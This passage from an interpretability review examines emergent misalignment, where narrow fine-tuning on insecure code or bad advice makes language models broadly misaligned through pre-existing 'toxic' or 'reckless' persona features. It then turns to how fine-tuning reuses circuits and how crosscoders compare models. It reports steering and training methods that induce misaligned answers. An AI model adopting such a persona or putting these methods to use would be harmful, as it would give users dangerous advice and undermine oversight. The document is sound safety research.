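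Reinforcement learning results support this account. Training OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, also caused broad misalignment when the grader rewarded bad advice. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so most of the resulting character must have come from the model itself. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

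The second experiment used a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained never to refuse a request for safety reasons. It became about as misaligned as the standard version. This counts against the view in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow fine-tuning works by eroding safety alignment, because this model had little safety training to erode. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more, as the erosion view predicts, although they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

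### From web pages to training examples

If fine-tuning strengthens characters already in the model, those characters should come from the pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the kind of text responsible. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. In all four, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, safety guidance and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

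Steering again worked in both directions. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, made a model fine-tuned on good advice give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for a model fine-tuned on bad advice. Only a fifth of the features the team selected as promising had any such effect, but random features from the same list of changed features had almost none.

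The team then measured how strongly one million web documents activated each feature that caused misalignment. The top documents included profiles of fictional villains, stories about domination and control, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data these four models were pretrained on, so the team used documents from an open corpus that probably resembles it. The match is also only a correlation, because a feature can respond to texts that had no part in forming it.

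The researchers paired each of these documents with a suitable user prompt and cleaned up its formatting, but kept the human author's content and tone. Unexpectedly, fine-tuning on these pairs did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that also became incoherent in 32% of its answers. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o-mini write a new question and answer based on each document, training on the results raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with incoherence below 10%. Questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% under the same conditions, so the villainous subject matter accounts for more than half of the effect.

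Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether broad misalignment requires the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of a language model. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it requires the form. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions and human-written answers from a public forum, and this caused broad misalignment. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated answers caused some, so part of the effect probably comes from fine-tuning on unfamiliar text of any quality.

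One interpretation from Vetter's team, which accounts for most of these results, is that fine-tuning connects a persona the model already knows to the assistant's role, rather than creating a new one. Training on exchanges in which the assistant itself answers like a villain makes this connection, while training on a story about a villain only teaches the model about a character type it already knew.

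### A subspace that exists before the bad training

The features in both studies came from comparisons with models that were already misaligned, so they may describe the result of the fine-tuning and reveal little about its cause. To address this, Nadaf, an independent researcher, first extracted a candidate structure from an untouched model, Alibaba's open chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and then tested it.

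The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice more, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical, any difference in the residual stream had to reflect how the model represented the speaker. Both versions follow an instruction, so a general tendency to follow prompts, which contaminated some of the value vectors in the previous section, should largely cancel out.

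From these differences Nadaf kept the four main directions for each of four domains: medicine, finance, extreme sports and code. Four directions span a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold the directions for domains $A$ and $B$, the overlap between their subspaces is

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_A^{\top} U_B \rVert_F^2$$

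which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces would have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average across domains was 0.513, and all six pairs of domains fell between 0.479 and 0.545.

Overlap above chance is weak evidence here. Writing style, which Nadaf measured in the same way with contrasts such as formal and casual, overlapped even more across domains (0.801), because formality looks much the same in medicine and in code. The overlap between the shared persona directions and the shared style directions is more informative. It was only 0.182, so the persona subspace is mostly something other than tone.

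Nadaf then intervened on the subspace in several ways. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The experiments used different set-ups, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
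| Remove a random subspace of the same size instead | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Add the subspace's direction to the model that had no bad training | 0.0% | up to 45.4% |
| Remove the subspace from the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Misalignment in the untouched model rose steadily with the strength of the addition, with rates of 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. At the highest usable strength, the model was more misaligned than the model trained on bad advice. This is stronger evidence than the earlier steering results because Nadaf set the direction before any misaligned model was available to derive it from.

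The prevention result has two weaknesses. The random subspace was the same size as the persona subspace but probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it was a milder intervention. Also, the model trained without the persona subspace did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either, and its score for bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. A reckless medical adviser may be one instance of a reckless character, in which case the narrow and broad misbehaviour should disappear together. But Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray any character, so the intervention may have removed more than a disposition to misbehave.

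Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. The subspace therefore seems necessary for this model to become misaligned, but it is not the only route by which misalignment then affects the output, unless this later intervention was just weaker.

### Why the weight edits failed

Blocking the subspace in the weight updates made no difference, and editing the weights after training did not help either. One edit, meant to separate a standing disposition to be bad from the ability to depict a bad author, damaged the ability at least as much as the disposition. A second edit subtracted the persona component, which made up 0.3% of the weight change from fine-tuning, and never reduced misalignment selectively.

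The third edit removed the subspace from the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona direction back at increasing strengths until misalignment returned. This took the same strength as in the unedited model, so the edit had not removed the disposition. About 97% of the subspace had re-formed inside the region the edit was meant to clear.

All three edits used the same simple method to translate activation directions into weights, and the results overlap with the directions in which misalignment is written only about as much as chance would predict. The failures therefore show that this method is a poor guide to where the disposition is stored, and that a direction can control a behaviour in the activations without identifying the weights that produce it. Other weight edits might still work, and pruning other weights can reduce emergent misalignment.

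### Evidence that optimisation matters too

Some of Nadaf's own measurements favour the accumulation account. He calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69% of the groups of questions, a step on insecure code raised this preference more than a step on the same code with the educational framing. But the difference between the two was only about 7% of the effect they shared, and by a scale-free measure, a step on harmless chat pushed in the same direction slightly more than insecure code did. Most of the early change is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, and only a small part is due to intent.

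After full training, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time with insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time with the educational version. In GPT-4o, emergent misalignment is defined by insecure code producing more misaligned answers than the educational version. This model did not show that difference, or even showed the reverse.

A test of spreading bad data across fields gave equally mixed results. If bad examples are evidence about an author, the same amount of bad data should be stronger evidence when it covers four fields than when it covers one. Nadaf found that training on four fields jointly raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding together four separately trained adapters did. But the difference changed sign when he also counted the change in the probability of aligned answers. The judge did not record a reliably higher share of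 misaligned answers after training on four fields than after training on one.

A purely inferential account also has trouble explaining the timing. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, saved copies during training and tested them on 240 prompts. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. In the runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the time it appeared. After 1,024 examples (eight steps of 128), DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was still no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. With the invented numbers above, two examples would have been enough. Outsiders cannot save copies of GPT-4o during training, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98%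 of the coding skill.

The late appearance of misalignment in models trained on insecure code does not rule out a pre-existing persona. A model may first reduce its loss by learning local patterns in code, and draw on the persona only when little else is left to improve. But the delay shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, produced misalignment in all 12 models, usually well before they had learned the task, and stopping early could not prevent it without losing much of the trained skill. However, reckless medical advice is already close to what the test questions measure, so less of this result counts as spread.

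Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For each of hundreds of real user prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful as this distance increased (an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). Models instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. With the same content, training examples written as requests for advice also caused significantly more misalignment than examples written as code. If fine-tuning had changed the model's whole character, the harm should not depend so much on distance or format.

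This is a good objection to the idea that the model becomes evil in every context, but a weaker one to the idea that training ties a persona more strongly to some contexts than to others. An instruction to be evil is meant to apply to the whole conversation, whereas training examples show how the assistant behaves in particular situations. If a model uses those examples as evidence about a character, the evidence could reasonably be stronger for situations that resemble them.

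Li and colleagues also dispute an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues (2025) that different kinds of bad data lead to nearly the same misalignment direction. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

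Nadaf found that the code subspace overlapped the others as much as they overlapped each other, which seems to conflict with this result. But he measured that overlap in a model that had not been fine-tuned, by telling it that the speaker was reckless. He also found a common direction across misaligned models, but that comparison covered only medical, financial and sports advice, all in a similar format. Both sets of results would hold if models have a general representation of recklessness that bad advice activates strongly and insecure code activates weakly, and if training on insecure code also causes changes specific to code. No one has yet tested this by applying Nadaf's subspace to a model clearly misaligned by training on insecure code.

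Some results also depend on incidental properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could again be shifted back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Wang's team had similarly found that 35 steps of training on secure code removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment. The length problem arose in data that the *Mirage* researchers generated themselves, so it does not overturn the GPT-4o finding, but it is a reason to check that finding with matched lengths.

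Together, these studies support a combination of the two accounts. The steering experiments and Nadaf's prevention result are hard to explain unless representations of character exist before the bad training and help its effects spread. Optimisation then affects how soon a model draws on these representations, how strongly, and for which prompts. The inference account explains why the misbehaviour has a recognisable personality, but it does not by itself predict that only two of the 12 open models would reliably show the effect after training on insecure code.

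### Are persona representations value-laden?

The persona features have evaluative content, since they respond to villains, mockery and recklessness. They also shift the model's choices in a consistent direction when researchers add them while the assistant is answering. But GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley's selected questions before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, even though it could already represent the toxic persona. A model needs that representation to follow a crime novel or recognise a jailbreak, and it can use it for those purposes without adopting the persona itself.

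The tilt therefore depends on which speaker the model connects the character to. The persona representation is like the harm detector's output $h$ in the refusal formula, and fine-tuning changes when it becomes active in the assistant's turn. Emotion vectors are similar, since they can represent a user's fear or the assistant's. Nadaf's subspace shows this especially clearly because he built it from the difference between a reckless speaker and a cautious one. The same directions distinguish both characters, and the value lies in which way training moves the assistant along them. A reusable persona representation can thus be neutral until training moves the assistant toward one of the characters.

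Evidence that the same machinery also serves a harmless purpose would better support neutrality, and one of Nadaf's experiments comes close to providing it. He prevented fine-tuning from changing a small set of weight directions that the misaligned models had in common. Misalignment fell modestly by his log-probability measure, but the model's score for depicting a bad character on request fell from 9.3 to 3.5. Blocking random directions left that ability intact. Portraying a villain on request and misaligned behaviour therefore appear to draw on some of the same weights, although he tested this at only one setting.

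No one has yet run the harder test of whether the toxic persona feature is harmful in some contexts and helpful in others. A researcher could strengthen the feature while the model screens comments for abuse, and see whether the model gets better at spotting abuse or starts to write it. If the model wrote abuse there too, that would suggest the feature itself favours harmful behaviour, and the case for neutrality would be much weaker.

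The evidence is thinner for the other two senses, origin and inseparability. On origin, Vetter's documents suggest that the slant comes from ordinary web writing about villains, but they are from a substitute corpus. Nadaf's model had already been through alignment training, so his subspace could come from pretraining, post-training or both. Marks and colleagues cite separate evidence that base models have a direction for assistant-like characters, which makes pretraining the more likely source of at least some persona structure. On inseparability, Nadaf found no way to reduce misalignment substantially while keeping the narrow bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein did so by stopping training earlier, which suggests that the narrow fault and the broad disposition are separable, at least for insecure code.

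Training may also give a model preferences in ways other than selecting a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a pleasant probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. Although the model was completing the user's words rather than speaking as the Assistant, it gave a probability of 88% to "heads", which led to the pleasant task, and 1% to "tails". Over many variants of the test, the base model's probabilities were typically close to even. Post-training had evidently shifted the model's predictions towards outcomes the Assistant prefers, even when the model was predicting the user's text.

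## Does fine-tuning build new machinery or reuse what is there?

Work on emergent misalignment suggests that bad training data strengthens characters a model could already represent. Researchers had earlier asked a broader question, whether fine-tuning changes a model's behavior by building new machinery or by reusing what is there. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, gave answers that later work still builds on. Their models are tiny or long outdated, so the studies now matter mainly for their ideas and methods.

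### A wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) considered whether fine-tuning might delete an unwanted ability, strengthen a competing one, or leave the unwanted one in place and add a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper.

To tell these apart, they needed networks whose abilities they knew exactly. They made some with Tracr, which turns a short program directly into transformer weights. The others were small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a network learned to count how often certain letters, mostly a, occurred in a string. Fine-tuning then taught it to count only b. In the strongest version of the test, every training string contained exactly one more b than a, so a network that could already count a could get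 every answer right by adding one.

When pretraining had included almost no practice at counting b, the network used this shortcut and did well only on strings where the pattern held. Pruning 5 to 15 neurons then restored its ability to count a and lowered its score on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could still recover the number of a's from the middle of the network. Both results suggest a wrapper, meaning that the network still counted the a's but a few later neurons changed how it used the count.

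Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned networks on their original task. When pretraining had covered both letters well, the networks recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, they took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had only learned to count b. This difference is modest, so pruning and probing are better evidence in that case.

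A test with language models trained on simple stories gave a similar result. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model put a twist in 56% of its stories and the control did so in 31%.

This design can detect whether a known ability survives, because the researchers chose the ability and had a test for it, but it cannot find a new ability that nobody thought to look for. The training strings also allowed a shortcut. When the researchers removed it and raised the learning rate from a hundredth to a tenth of the pretraining rate, attention in a compiled network did move away from the letter "a". Gentle fine-tuning therefore tends to produce a wrapper when an existing ability is nearly good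 enough.

Jain and colleagues warned that developers might accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" while fine-tuning it for an unrelated task. That prediction is reasonable, but counting letters and leaving out plot twists don't involve choosing between better and worse conduct.

### A stronger circuit for the same job

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it on a task that requires remembering what is in which box. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as the apple in box F and the computer in box Q, then breaks off after "Box F contains the".

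Researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads find the right object's position in the list, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to find the object and copy its name. To test whether the heads carry position, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt with different objects and boxes. The model then named whichever object was at the position the patch specified.

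The table shows each model's score when intact and when the researchers ablated all but the same 72 heads. Random sets of heads scored 1% or less.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (low-rank adapter) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

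In the arithmetic models, the original 72 heads alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B, so the old circuit had improved. But these heads did not account for the full gain. When the researchers searched those models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and the added heads performed the same functions as the old ones.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers ran the same prompt through Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model, then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped. Llama-7B could use these activations unchanged, so the models must encode the information in compatible ways.

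Both early studies found evidence of reuse, but they differ on what happens to the reused part. A wrapper leaves the old computation intact and changes what follows it. In the box task, the reused part itself produced a better output after fine-tuning. In the refusal formula, a wrapper changes $w$ and a stronger circuit changes $h$.

The box study also had limitations. It searched only for attention heads and counted every MLP block as part of the circuit, so it could not show whether fine-tuning reorganised the MLPs. The patch at the fetching heads also carries any improvement from earlier in the network. The study covered only one task, which the base model could already do fairly well.

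Prakash and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is much less likely to introduce dangerous behaviour if the base model is safe. Emergent misalignment is a problem for this argument because fine-tuning can strengthen a persona that even a safe base model would need to represent.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

The box study and the letter-counting study each followed an ability that the researchers had picked beforehand. A crosscoder lets researchers compare two models without picking an ability first. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as an extension of the sparse autoencoder. The crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models and gives each feature a direction in each model.

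Researchers feed the same text $x$ to the base model and the chat model and record an activation from each, usually in a middle layer. The encoder combines the two into a single list of feature activations:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{base}} h^{\text{base}}(x) + W^{\text{chat}} h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b\right)$$

Each model's activation is then rebuilt from that one list, using the model's own directions. For model $m$, which is either base or chat,

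$$\hat{h}^{m}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\,m} + b^{m}$$

where $d_j^{\,m}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in model $m$. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the list sparse:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h^{m} - \hat{h}^{m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, a long base direction would add to the penalty for no benefit, so training shrinks it. The lengths of the two directions should therefore show which model uses the feature. The usual measure is the relative norm:

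$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, 1 if its base direction has zero length, and 0 if its chat direction has zero length. Under one common set of cut-offs, features are base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A feature whose chat direction is twice as long as its base direction scores 0.75, so it belongs to none of these groups.

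Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear clusters, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Only four to five thousand features were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features pointed in much the same direction in both models. A few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposed directions, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They described the work as preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

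This looks like strong evidence for reuse, since 99% of the dictionary was not specific to either model. But which cluster a feature falls into depends on the training loss as well as on the models.

### Two ways to mistake an old concept for a new one

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look as if it exists only in the chat model.

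They call the first "complete shrinkage." In a simplified example, suppose a feature's activation is fixed at 1 and the concept is present in a model with strength $a$. For a direction of length $r$, the error plus the penalty is $(a - r)^2 + \lambda r$, which is smallest at $r = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that would be negative. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, a concept with strength 1.0 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8 there, while the same concept with strength 0.2 in the base model gets a length of zero. The relative norm is then exactly 1, even though the base model contains the concept.

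The other is latent decoupling. If both models have the same concept, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, at a penalty of $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, or with two features, one base-only and one chat-only, at a penalty of $f\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert$. The two penalties are equal, so using the shared feature does not lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

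Their correction tests each supposedly chat-only feature against the base model's activations. For feature $j$, they find the multiple of its chat direction that fits those activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i} \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's result by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two artefacts apart, they repeat the calculation on the part of the base activation that the crosscoder rebuilt and on the part it missed. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, and decoupling leaves it in the rebuilt part.

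When they applied this test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed. A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely avoided the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts and drops the rest, with no penalty on the length of a direction. Because the number is fixed, splitting one concept between two features uses up two of the activations it can keep. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK were genuine.

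### What chat training added

The surviving features are easy to recognise. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates on stereotypes about a group of people, such as a user's remark about disliking the French, but not when a user asks how to build a bomb. Other features detect false claims by the user, jokes, missing information and requests for a particular length. A feature for personal questions has an activation of 57 when a user asks "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?"

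To test whether the features affect predictions, Minder and colleagues added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions near the start of each reply were from the chat model's own. The half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%.

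Using every feature in the dictionary closed 78% of that early gap, but only 59% of the gap over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful than the part it reconstructed. A list of chat-only features therefore captures only some of what fine-tuning changed.

About 40% of these features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the better half of the features. This fits the evidence from Claude's workspace that post-training makes the Assistant's reaction appear before the reply starts. But the base model had presumably seen few such markers in pretraining, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliar formatting.

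A chat-only feature may also have existed in the base model. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that is now active in different places. Suppose the base model represents harm when it reads a crime report but not when it reads a user's question, and chat training makes the same direction active on both. On chat prompts, the direction would be active only in the chat model, so the crosscoder could list it as chat-only. The refusal features might therefore be new machinery, or old machinery that chat training made active on different inputs.

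### Crosscoders built to find smaller differences

Later work has tried to make crosscoders more sensitive to differences. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that the standard kind misses the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and common shared features reduce the error more than rare new ones. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and adds a second loss:

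$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}}\right) z_{\Delta} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation, $z_{\Delta}$ contains only the reserved features, and each of the two $W$ matrices holds one model's directions. The reserved features alone must account for the gap between the two activations. To widen the gap, the researchers have both models write replies to general prompts, then run each reply through both models.

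They tested this on ten models, each with a known peculiarity from narrow fine-tuning, such as a false belief, a secret word or emergent misalignment. In every case, the method recovered features that controlled the peculiarity. In one misaligned model, the strongest feature was most active on seductive role-play, manipulation and risky investments, so it resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. The procedure also steers the original model with each direction. If the behaviour appears there too, the original model could already produce it, which a relative norm cannot show.

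Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further by reserving some features for each model, fixing their directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives. Because a reserved feature is exclusive by construction, its relative norm can't show whether the concept it represents is exclusive too. The researchers therefore tested this separately by translating the feature's direction into the other model and comparing the effects of steering.

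They applied the method to unrelated models. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Steering with the first feature increased or reduced censorship on sensitive topics. These features look much more like dispositions than a joke detector does. But Qwen and Llama differ at every stage of training, including pretraining, so comparing them cannot show which stage produced these features.

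*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports another problem with exclusive features, which tend to be active on more texts and to mix more meanings than shared ones. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts from an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning and continues training it to see how each feature changes.

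### Similar activations, different features

Another way to look for change is to apply the same frozen autoencoder to a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B. He fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, with 2,000 examples each, and on tool use, with 50. He then compared each copy's activations in three layers with the original model's, both directly and as lists of autoencoder features. The table gives the cosine similarities between the fine-tuned and original models in an early and a late layer.

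| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw similarities suggest that almost nothing changed, but the feature similarities suggest otherwise. Part of the explanation is that when two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the component of one at right angles to the other is still 28% of its length. A change of that size can easily push many features above or below their activation thresholds.

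The lower figures also need caution. The autoencoder was fitted to the original model, and such autoencoders often become less accurate after fine-tuning, so some of the fall may be due to autoencoder error. Chopra does not compare the fall with the effect of a random change of the same size. The model is also very small and had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further training on an assistant, not the effect of turning a base model into one.

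Chopra reports that safety training changed 30 features in an early layer (layer 7) and 10 in a late one (layer 22). The other tasks changed at least as many features in the late layer as in the early one. If this result held up, it would suggest that safety training alters how a model initially represents a request, as well as what it does afterwards.

But the evidence for this is weak. The method picks out unusual directions of change, then lists the ten features that each one disturbs most, so the figures of 30 and 10 reflect three directions in one layer and one in the other. The table shows the opposite pattern, with safety training changing the features much more in layer 22 than in layer 7.

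Another language model sorted the labels on these features by topic. Only two of the 30 early features and none of the ten late ones concerned safety, while many were about reasoning, layout or code. Training on logical inference also disturbed features for computer code, which made up four of the ten features it affected most in layer 22. The samples are small, but they suggest that even narrow training changes features with no obvious connection to the task.

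### Circuits that move

The claim that fine-tuning reuses a circuit usually assumes that the circuit stays where it was. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this by extracting circuits again and again while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Their components are individual weight matrices, and they measure the effect $I$ of each connection by patching it. The distance between the model before training, $\theta$, and after it, $\theta'$, is the total change in those effects:

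$$CD = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{\theta}(i \to j) - I_{\theta'}(i \to j) \right|$$

Fine-tuning changed the circuits considerably, with connections in the attention blocks changing much more than those in the MLP blocks. This happened even on a pronoun-choice task where the model was already more than 85% accurate.

A second experiment tested whether the old circuit could usefully guide training. Some developers try to limit side effects by finding the components responsible for a skill and training only those. Chen and colleagues did this for arithmetic with the 800 most important components. It worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP components. The benefit apparently came from training fewer components, regardless of which ones. Results improved substantially when they chose the components from a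 circuit extracted after ordinary fine-tuning, but that requires fine-tuning the model first.

They argue that choosing components in advance seems to work in other studies because those studies deal with facts, which depend more on MLP blocks. Their own test gives this some support, though all four differences are small. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, the chosen components beat random ones by 2.0 percentage points on forgetting and 1.6 on keeping other abilities. For a pattern-copying skill that depends on attention, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 points.

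Some of the change in the circuits may also be measurement noise. Makou and colleagues found that two circuits for the same task in the same model can look quite different depending on the sample of prompts. Chen and colleagues compared circuits from random fifths of the data and found that the attention circuits, which had seemed to change most, agreed with each other less than the MLP circuits did.

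This is compatible with the box-tracking result, because a circuit can survive fine-tuning and still handle a smaller share of the task. Prakash and colleagues found that the original heads were still enough to do most of the task. But the arithmetic models also used about a hundred more heads, which would count as movement by the distance measure.

### Why finding a fact does not show where to edit it

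A related assumption is that the best place to change something in a model is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for simple facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, the researchers used Causal Tracing, a form of activation patching. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then restore the clean activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.5, those layers have a tracing effect of 0.54, because restoring them recovered 54% of what the noise removed.

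They then edited the same fact with ROME, a method that alters one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If location mattered, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

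Across all the combinations of editing method and goal tested, the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in scores. ROME alone would be weak evidence for this, because it scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the result also held for editing methods that left more, and for other goals, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident in it.

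Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Nadaf's failed attempts to edit the persona subspace out of a model's weights also suggest that these places can differ. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts in two older models, so dispositions may behave differently.

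### What it takes to show that machinery stayed the same

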